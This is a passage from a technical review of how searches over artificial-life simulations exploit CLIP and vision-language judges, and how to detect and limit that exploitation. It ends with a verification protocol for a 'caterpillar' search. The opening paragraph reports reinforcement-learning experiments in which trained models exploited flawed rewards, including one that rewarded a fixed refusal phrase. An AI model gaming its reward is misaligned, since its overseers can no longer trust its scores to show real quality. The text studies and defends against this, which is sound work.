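Larger models exploited both rewards less, and the better reward helped at every size. With the poor reward, 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. A separate test, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, gave a high reward for one exact refusal phrase and a negative reward for everything else. There, larger size clearly helped with only one of three training algorithms. The model that classified the answers may have overlooked some mistakes because it belongs to the same family as the trained models.

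Adding a check on visual evidence had mixed results. When a program searched the answer for keywords about the image, exploitation rose slightly at every size. When a vision-language model checked the evidence in a task about charts, exploitation fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the reliability of the check, but the two tasks also differed.

These results don't carry over directly to a search in Lenia or Particle Life, where the optimizer adjusts a simulation and no model is being trained. A researcher can still choose the size of the judge, but the evidence on whether a larger judge is better is mixed. In FailBench, the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-VL rose from 0.53 with 2 billion parameters to 0.65 with 4 billion and 0.69 with 8 billion. Seo's larger judge was also much less sensitive to order than the small one. But when Gumbsch and colleagues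 replaced their 8-billion-parameter judge with one of 32 billion, the robots learned no better, and on one of the two tasks they may have learned less.

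## Checking results and making the judge harder to exploit

No judge's scores alone can show that a search has succeeded. Other checks take little computation compared with the search itself. For example, the caterpillar search ran 160,000 simulations, and rerunning its winner from 20 new random starts takes only 20 more.

### Before the search

A researcher can first test whether the judge distinguishes success from failure by scoring known matches, near misses, blank frames and noise. A new simulation may not have produced a match yet, but the researcher can make one. In Particle Life, a short program can place the particles in a row of round segments and draw them with the usual renderer. Near misses could be a ring of segments, a smooth rod, or separate segments scattered over the plane. Blank frames and noise show how high an image with no recognizable subject scores on the prompt.

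Twenty matches and 20 near misses make 400 pairs. If the match outscores the near miss in only about half of them, the judge can't guide the search, and the researcher should change the colours, the prompt or the encoder before running it.

Near misses matter because a judge can do well on easy failures and still be useless on hard ones. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) had models score written accounts of an object's path under shuffled cups against a video. Some false accounts gave the wrong starting cup, though the video openly showed the right one. Others had the correct start and end and were wrong only in between. In the six model-task combinations that passed preliminary checks, the true account outscored the first kind of false account 85 to 96 per cent of the time, but outscored the second kind only 46 to 58 per cent of the time, which is near chance.

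The choice of test also affects which judge a researcher picks. Weng and Huang compared four models, each with and without written reasoning, on 400 natural videos. They picked one judge for its accuracy on statements that denied an event had happened at all, and another for its accuracy on statements with one wrong detail. On the second kind of statement, the first judge was 8.9 percentage points less accurate than the other.

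For a prompt sequence such as "one cell", then "two cells", the equivalent near miss is a video in which the second cell forms out of the background. Weng and Huang's strictest test is a good template for checking a judge that accepts video. It pairs two videos that have the same first and last frames but require opposite answers, and counts a success only if the model gets both right, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, four models scored 2 to 9 per cent. With written reasoning, three of them scored 70 to 100 per cent, although reasoning brought no significant gain on the natural videos.

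A test before the search covers only the failures that someone thought of. Rocamonde and colleagues used images closer to those an optimizer produces. They defined kneeling as having both knees on the floor without losing balance, then labelled frames from controllers saved during an earlier training run. A short pilot search could supply similar images for Particle Life.

### During the search

Saving the best candidate every few hundred iterations lets the researcher return to an earlier one if later ones are worse. To detect this, the researcher needs a second measure that the search doesn't optimize. Particle Life records the position of every particle, so a program can count the separate clusters and measure how elongated the largest one is. Misleading colours can't affect these measures, but they cover only the properties someone chose to include. In ZapGPT, for instance, the average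 distance between cells could rise while the cells bunched together in the corners.

*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) describes a checker for ordinary pictures built on Grounded-SAM, which locates named objects in an image. The checker combines the presence, number, colours and relative positions of objects into a score from 0 to 1. Using it on a simulation would first require testing whether it can find objects made of dots.

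The warning sign is a score that keeps rising while the second measure stalls or falls. Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores while training image generators on one or two of them. Three showed no consistent upward trend whichever scores were used for training, and this would not have been visible from the training scores alone. Tracking a second measure doesn't detect flaws that affect neither measure, or a mismatch that exists from the start and never gets worse.

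### After the search

The next checks apply to the winner, and each one exposes a different kind of failure.

| Check | Failure it reveals | Failure it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New random starts | The setting worked from one lucky start | The judge overrates this kind of picture every time |
| A longer run | The shape appeared only around the scored step | The shape lasts but doesn't behave as intended |
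| Other colours and backgrounds | The score came from the drawing style | The shape itself is wrong |
| Crops, shifts and blur | The score depended on an exact arrangement of pixels | Misleading features repeat across the picture |
| Other camera views, in 3D | The object matches only from the scored sides | The judge overrates the object from every side |
| A judge from another model family | The error is peculiar to the first judge | Both judges make the same error |
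| People who don't know the prompt | People don't recognize the picture | The process behind the picture is wrong, or the prompt left something out |

A drop in score after one of these changes doesn't always mean failure, because a genuine caterpillar may also score lower in unfamiliar colours. It helps to change the known matches in the same way and compare the drops. If the simulated world wraps around at the edges, sliding the picture sideways is an exact test, because any change in the score comes from the judge.

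Blurring is a weaker test for evolved pictures than for those made with gradients. When Freiberger and colleagues blurred one square at a time, fooling images lost 0.1 to 0.2 of their similarity score, more than real paintings did. But the fooling image made with an evolution strategy lost less than the two made with gradients.

Human raters should name what they see before they get any list of options, because a label can make a resemblance seem obvious. The winning simulation should also be mixed in with unoptimized ones, so that raters don't assume every picture shows something. Rocamonde and colleagues rated their own robots, and acknowledge that this protocol was very basic and might be biased. They published videos so that readers could judge for themselves, and recommend independent monitoring of systems trained with a vision-language model as the judge.

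### Why the search's own judge can't confirm the winner

The winner's score is the sum of the picture's quality, the judge's error on that kind of picture, and the luck of the random start. The search selects for a high total, so the winner is likely to be high on all three. Rerunning the winner from new random starts removes the luck but not the judge's error, because the same judge will overrate the same kind of picture again.

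A second judge helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. In the earlier example with ordinary errors, the best of 160,000 pictures scored about 6.4, of which 3.2 was quality and 3.2 was error. Suppose a second judge, with errors of the same size, scores that picture. If its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, its expected score is 3.2, the true quality. The expected score rises to 4.8 if the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 6.4 if they are identical.

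*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in image generation by having a model pick the best of many images, then grading the picks with either the same model or a different one. When ImageReward, a model of human preferences, did both jobs, the grade rose by 270 per cent over images generated without selection. The gain was 40 per cent when HPSv3 did both jobs and 26 per cent when VQAScore did. Part of the 270 per cent comes from ImageReward's low starting value, which makes any gain look large in relative terms. When a general vision-language model picked the images, all three grades rose, by 6 to 14 per cent. These gains are better evidence of real improvement because the grading models had no part in the selection.

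Other work on image generation makes the same distinction. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) uses the final evaluation metric to guide a search, but calls the result only a proof of concept. *Keystone* (2026) prints certain example images only if GPT-5.4, which none of the compared methods uses, also judges them right or wrong as labelled. GPT-5.4 is instructed to check that every object is present in the right number, colour and position. This makes the printed examples more trustworthy, but it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

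### Narrowing the modality gap

Freiberger and colleagues tested a defence that changes the similarity score. Let **d** be the vector from the average image embedding to the average text embedding. The defence replaces each image embedding **x** with **x** + λ**d** and each text embedding **y** with **y** − λ**d**, then computes the cosine as usual. They set λ to 0.25, which halves the distance between the two averages.

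For a single prompt, the dot product becomes

**x** · **y** − λ **x** · **d** + a constant.

The shift therefore lowers an image's score more the further its embedding lies towards the text embeddings. Dividing by the length of **x** + λ**d** adds to the penalty, because that length also grows as the embedding moves towards the texts. If fooling images get their high scores by crossing the gap, as Freiberger and colleagues believe, the shift removes much of their advantage.

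The shift worked very well against existing fooling images but only partly against new ones. The image evolved for 25 categories had outscored 97.92 per cent of real photographs of those categories, and after the shift it outscored only 1.28 per cent. Running the evolution strategy again on the shifted model produced an image that outscored 38.64 per cent, and gradient ascent produced one that outscored 63.2 per cent.

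The shift takes almost no computation, but it can make CLIP less accurate, and Freiberger and colleagues chose λ to limit that loss. They also computed the averages from photographs and category names, so a researcher would need to recompute them for pictures of simulations. The shift may be more useful as a check than as a defence. A researcher could run the search with the ordinary score and apply the shift only to the winner, which would not have adapted to it. However, both scores come from the same encoders, so they share many errors.

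### Detecting fooling images

Freiberger and colleagues also trained a network to recognize fooling images. They altered photographs by gradient ascent until CLIP matched each one to 25 random categories, then trained the network on 60,000 pictures, half altered and half original. On 10,000 new pictures, it was right 99.01 per cent of the time.

This accuracy may not carry over to evolved images. The test pictures were made with the same gradient method as the training pictures and targeted the same smaller version of CLIP. The detector learned to spot the traces that this method leaves in photographs. Freiberger and colleagues did not test it on evolved images, which have grainier, higher-contrast patterns. Pictures of Lenia or Particle Life resemble neither group, so the detector might flag all of them or none. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless pictures, that would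 be 1,600 of the 160,000 in the caterpillar search.

They also retrained CLIP to assign noise and evolved fooling images to a special label, and kept evolving the fooling image as training went on. The retrained model gave low scores to noise and to the original fooling image, but a new evolutionary search found an image that scored about as high as real photographs. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) proposes using searches to find a judge's weaknesses and then training a more robust judge on them. The retraining experiment suggests that a single round of this is not enough.

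### Several judges at once

Combining judges makes the score harder to exploit if each judge rejects what the others wrongly accept. Taking the minimum of their scores, rather than the average, keeps one judge's high score from hiding another's low score. If two judges score one picture 0.9 and 0.1, and both score another 0.5, the average treats the pictures as equal, while the minimum ranks the second higher. The scores first need a common scale, such as each candidate's rank within its batch.

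No way of combining judges helps with a flaw that none of them detects, such as the distorted objects in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Judges with different names may also be closely related, because many generative models process images with an encoder trained much like CLIP.

*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) found that LLaVA-OneVision, a generative model, took up to 36 times as long to run as lightweight judges and used up to nine times as much memory. On prompts that combine several objects and properties, LLaVA-OneVision and ImageReward gave the best results and showed the least sign of being exploited by the search. Rawal and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that ImageReward is particularly easy to over-optimize, so a judge's performance on one task doesn't reliably predict its performance on another.

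Once a judge is used in the search, its scores are no longer independent evidence about the result. A researcher with three judges may therefore do better to search with two and keep the third for the final check.

### Penalizing known mistakes

If the judges share a blind spot, a researcher can build another judge for that specific mistake. Hong and colleagues did this for distorted objects with about 200 labelled images. They started from a plain question to Qwen2.5-VL about whether the picture contained unrealistic artifacts. A program then repeatedly rewrote the question, using examples that the model had got wrong, much as Demo2Reward does. The score is the probability of "no":

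score = *p*(no) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no)).

In pairs of images with and without artifacts, this score was higher for the clean image 80 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half, compared with 39 to 68 per cent for the existing rewards. The 80 per cent may be too high if the test pairs include images that Hong and colleagues used to tune the question.

Adding the score to training also improved the results. For the smaller generator trained on HPS, GPT-4o's rating of realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while its aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Some of that fall may be desirable, since HPS had encouraged oversaturated colours. The score still ranked the flawed image higher in 39 of 202 pairs, so an optimizer could exploit some of its errors.

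A particle simulation has no natural equivalent of a bent tennis racket. A researcher could instead label failures from earlier searches, such as a caterpillar in two pieces, and tune a question about them. Labelling takes time, and the new judge covers only failures someone has already noticed.

Using the probability of an answer also reduces ties. When Rawal and colleagues asked a model to rate images from 1 to 10 in whole numbers, several images shared the top rating for over 80 per cent of prompts. Probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so they can rank candidates that would otherwise tie.

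### Confidence thresholds

Setting a minimum probability for "yes" makes a yes-or-no judge stricter. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained robots partly on imagined attempts that a video model generated and a judge filtered. The judge was a version of Qwen3-VL fine-tuned on labelled attempts by real robots. In a test on 40 hand-labelled attempts, such a judge accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures when it gave plain yes-or-no answers. The paper reports that accepting an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 greatly reduced the number of false positives.

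Forty attempts are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if the stricter judge had rejected all 18 failures, its true rate of false positives could still be as high as about 15 per cent. The results on real robots are better evidence. The robots' average success rate over five tasks rose from 46 to 86.8 per cent, whereas training on successful real attempts alone gave 75.2 per cent.

A higher threshold usually rejects more real successes too. In *VLAW*, this mattered little because the video model could generate plenty of attempts. But *VLAW* used the judge only to filter attempts, 500 per task in each round. An evolution strategy that maximized the probability of "yes" would search for any picture that scores above 0.8, including those the judge gets wrong. A threshold is therefore safer as a filter after the search than as the search's objective.

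### Limiting what the search can do

Some defences restrict the search without changing the judge. A search over 3D objects can average the scores from several camera views, as Tian's did, but each extra view means rendering and scoring every candidate once more. Moving the cameras at random in each iteration would cover more angles but make the scores noisier. A simpler precaution is to reserve one camera view for the final check.

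Restricting the substrate can also reduce the number of possible fooling images, although it doesn't always help, as the CPPN images showed. But a restricted substrate may also be unable to produce the intended concept. With fewer than the 1,000 particles that Kumar and colleagues found necessary, Particle Life might produce fewer fooling images but also fail to produce a caterpillar.

Early stopping limits how far the search can exploit the judge's errors. It also saves computation, but the score alone doesn't show when to stop. If the search stops too early, the caterpillar may not have formed yet, but quality can also fall almost from the start, as in *Better Call Reward*. If candidates are saved during the run, the researcher can use the second measure to choose the stopping point afterwards. That choice is also a form of selection, but a much weaker one than the search. The best of 20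 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.9, compared with 4.5 for the best of 160,000.

People can also steer the search while it runs. Picking every parent by hand is tiring, so Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla (2025), in *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, let the user state a requirement instead, such as how much of the picture should be dark. The program starts half of its new experiments from earlier results that meet the requirement and the other half from any earlier result, which keeps the collection varied. If the user changes the requirement, the program relabels its past results and continues.

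They tested this with a fixed requirement on the share of lit pixels in place of a human user. In Gray-Scott, a simulation of two chemicals that react and spread, 13.66 per cent of the new pictures met the requirement, compared with 0.68 per cent for random settings. In Lenia the figures were 19.46 and 8.33 per cent. Some of the gain came from the exploration method, which without guidance reached about 5.6 per cent in Gray-Scott and 11 per cent in Lenia. Each Gray-Scott picture took 412 milliseconds, compared with 155 for random settings, but the time per acceptable picture fell from 23 seconds to 3.

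Morel and colleagues point out that users can't express everything they want as an explicit requirement of this kind. A user could easily set a minimum length, for example, but couldn't write a similar requirement for "looks like a caterpillar." The person who guides a search knows its target, so someone else has to do the blind rating.

### A protocol for the caterpillar

The numbers in this protocol are one reasonable choice. A team could choose others, as long as it does so before the search.

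1. **Describe success.** A caterpillar is an unbroken row of at least five round segments, at least three times as long as it is wide. A ring or a branching body fails. If the caterpillar has to crawl, the description says so, and the team checks it on video.
2. **Test the judge.** The team fixes the colours and makes 20 known matches, 20 near misses and a few blank and noisy frames. It starts the search only if CLIP scores the match higher in at least 80 per cent of the 400 pairs.
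3. **Search and save.** The search runs for 10,000 iterations of 16 candidates, as in the original. The program saves the best candidate every 500 iterations, along with its number of clusters and the length and width of the largest.
4. **Choose one winner.** Of the 20 saved candidates, the team takes the one with the highest CLIP score that also meets the required proportions. If none does, the search has failed.
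5. **Rerun it.** The winner runs from 20 new random starts for 2,000 steps, twice the original length. Someone who took no part in the search compares the pictures at 1,000 and 2,000 steps with the description.
6. **Change the picture and the judge.** The program redraws the 1,000-step pictures in other colours and slides them sideways, then does the same with the known matches and near misses. A judge from another model family scores them all.
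7. **Ask people.** Twenty people who don't know the prompt each see a different rerun among unrelated simulations. They say what it looks like, then choose from ten labels that include "caterpillar", "snake" and "string of beads". Another 20 people do the same with the known matches, to show how recognizable a caterpillar made of dots can be.

The team rejects the winner if any of the following is true:

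- Fewer than 16 of the 20 reruns fit the description at both times. A setting that works only 60 per cent of the time would pass this test about once in 20 attempts.
- The second judge scores the reruns above the near misses in less than 80 per cent of pairs, in either the original or the changed pictures.
- Fewer than 10 of the 20 people choose "caterpillar" for the reruns.

If fewer than 10 people recognize the known matches either, the winner still fails, but the drawing style may be the cause. The team should change the style before searching again.

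The reruns need about 40,000 simulation steps, compared with 160 million for the search, so the checks mainly take people's time. Testing other saved candidates after a rejection until one passes raises the chance of accepting a bad one. If each bad candidate had a 5 per cent chance of passing and the results were independent, at least one of 20 would pass 64 per cent of the time. A candidate that passes after others have failed should therefore be retested with new random starts and new raters.
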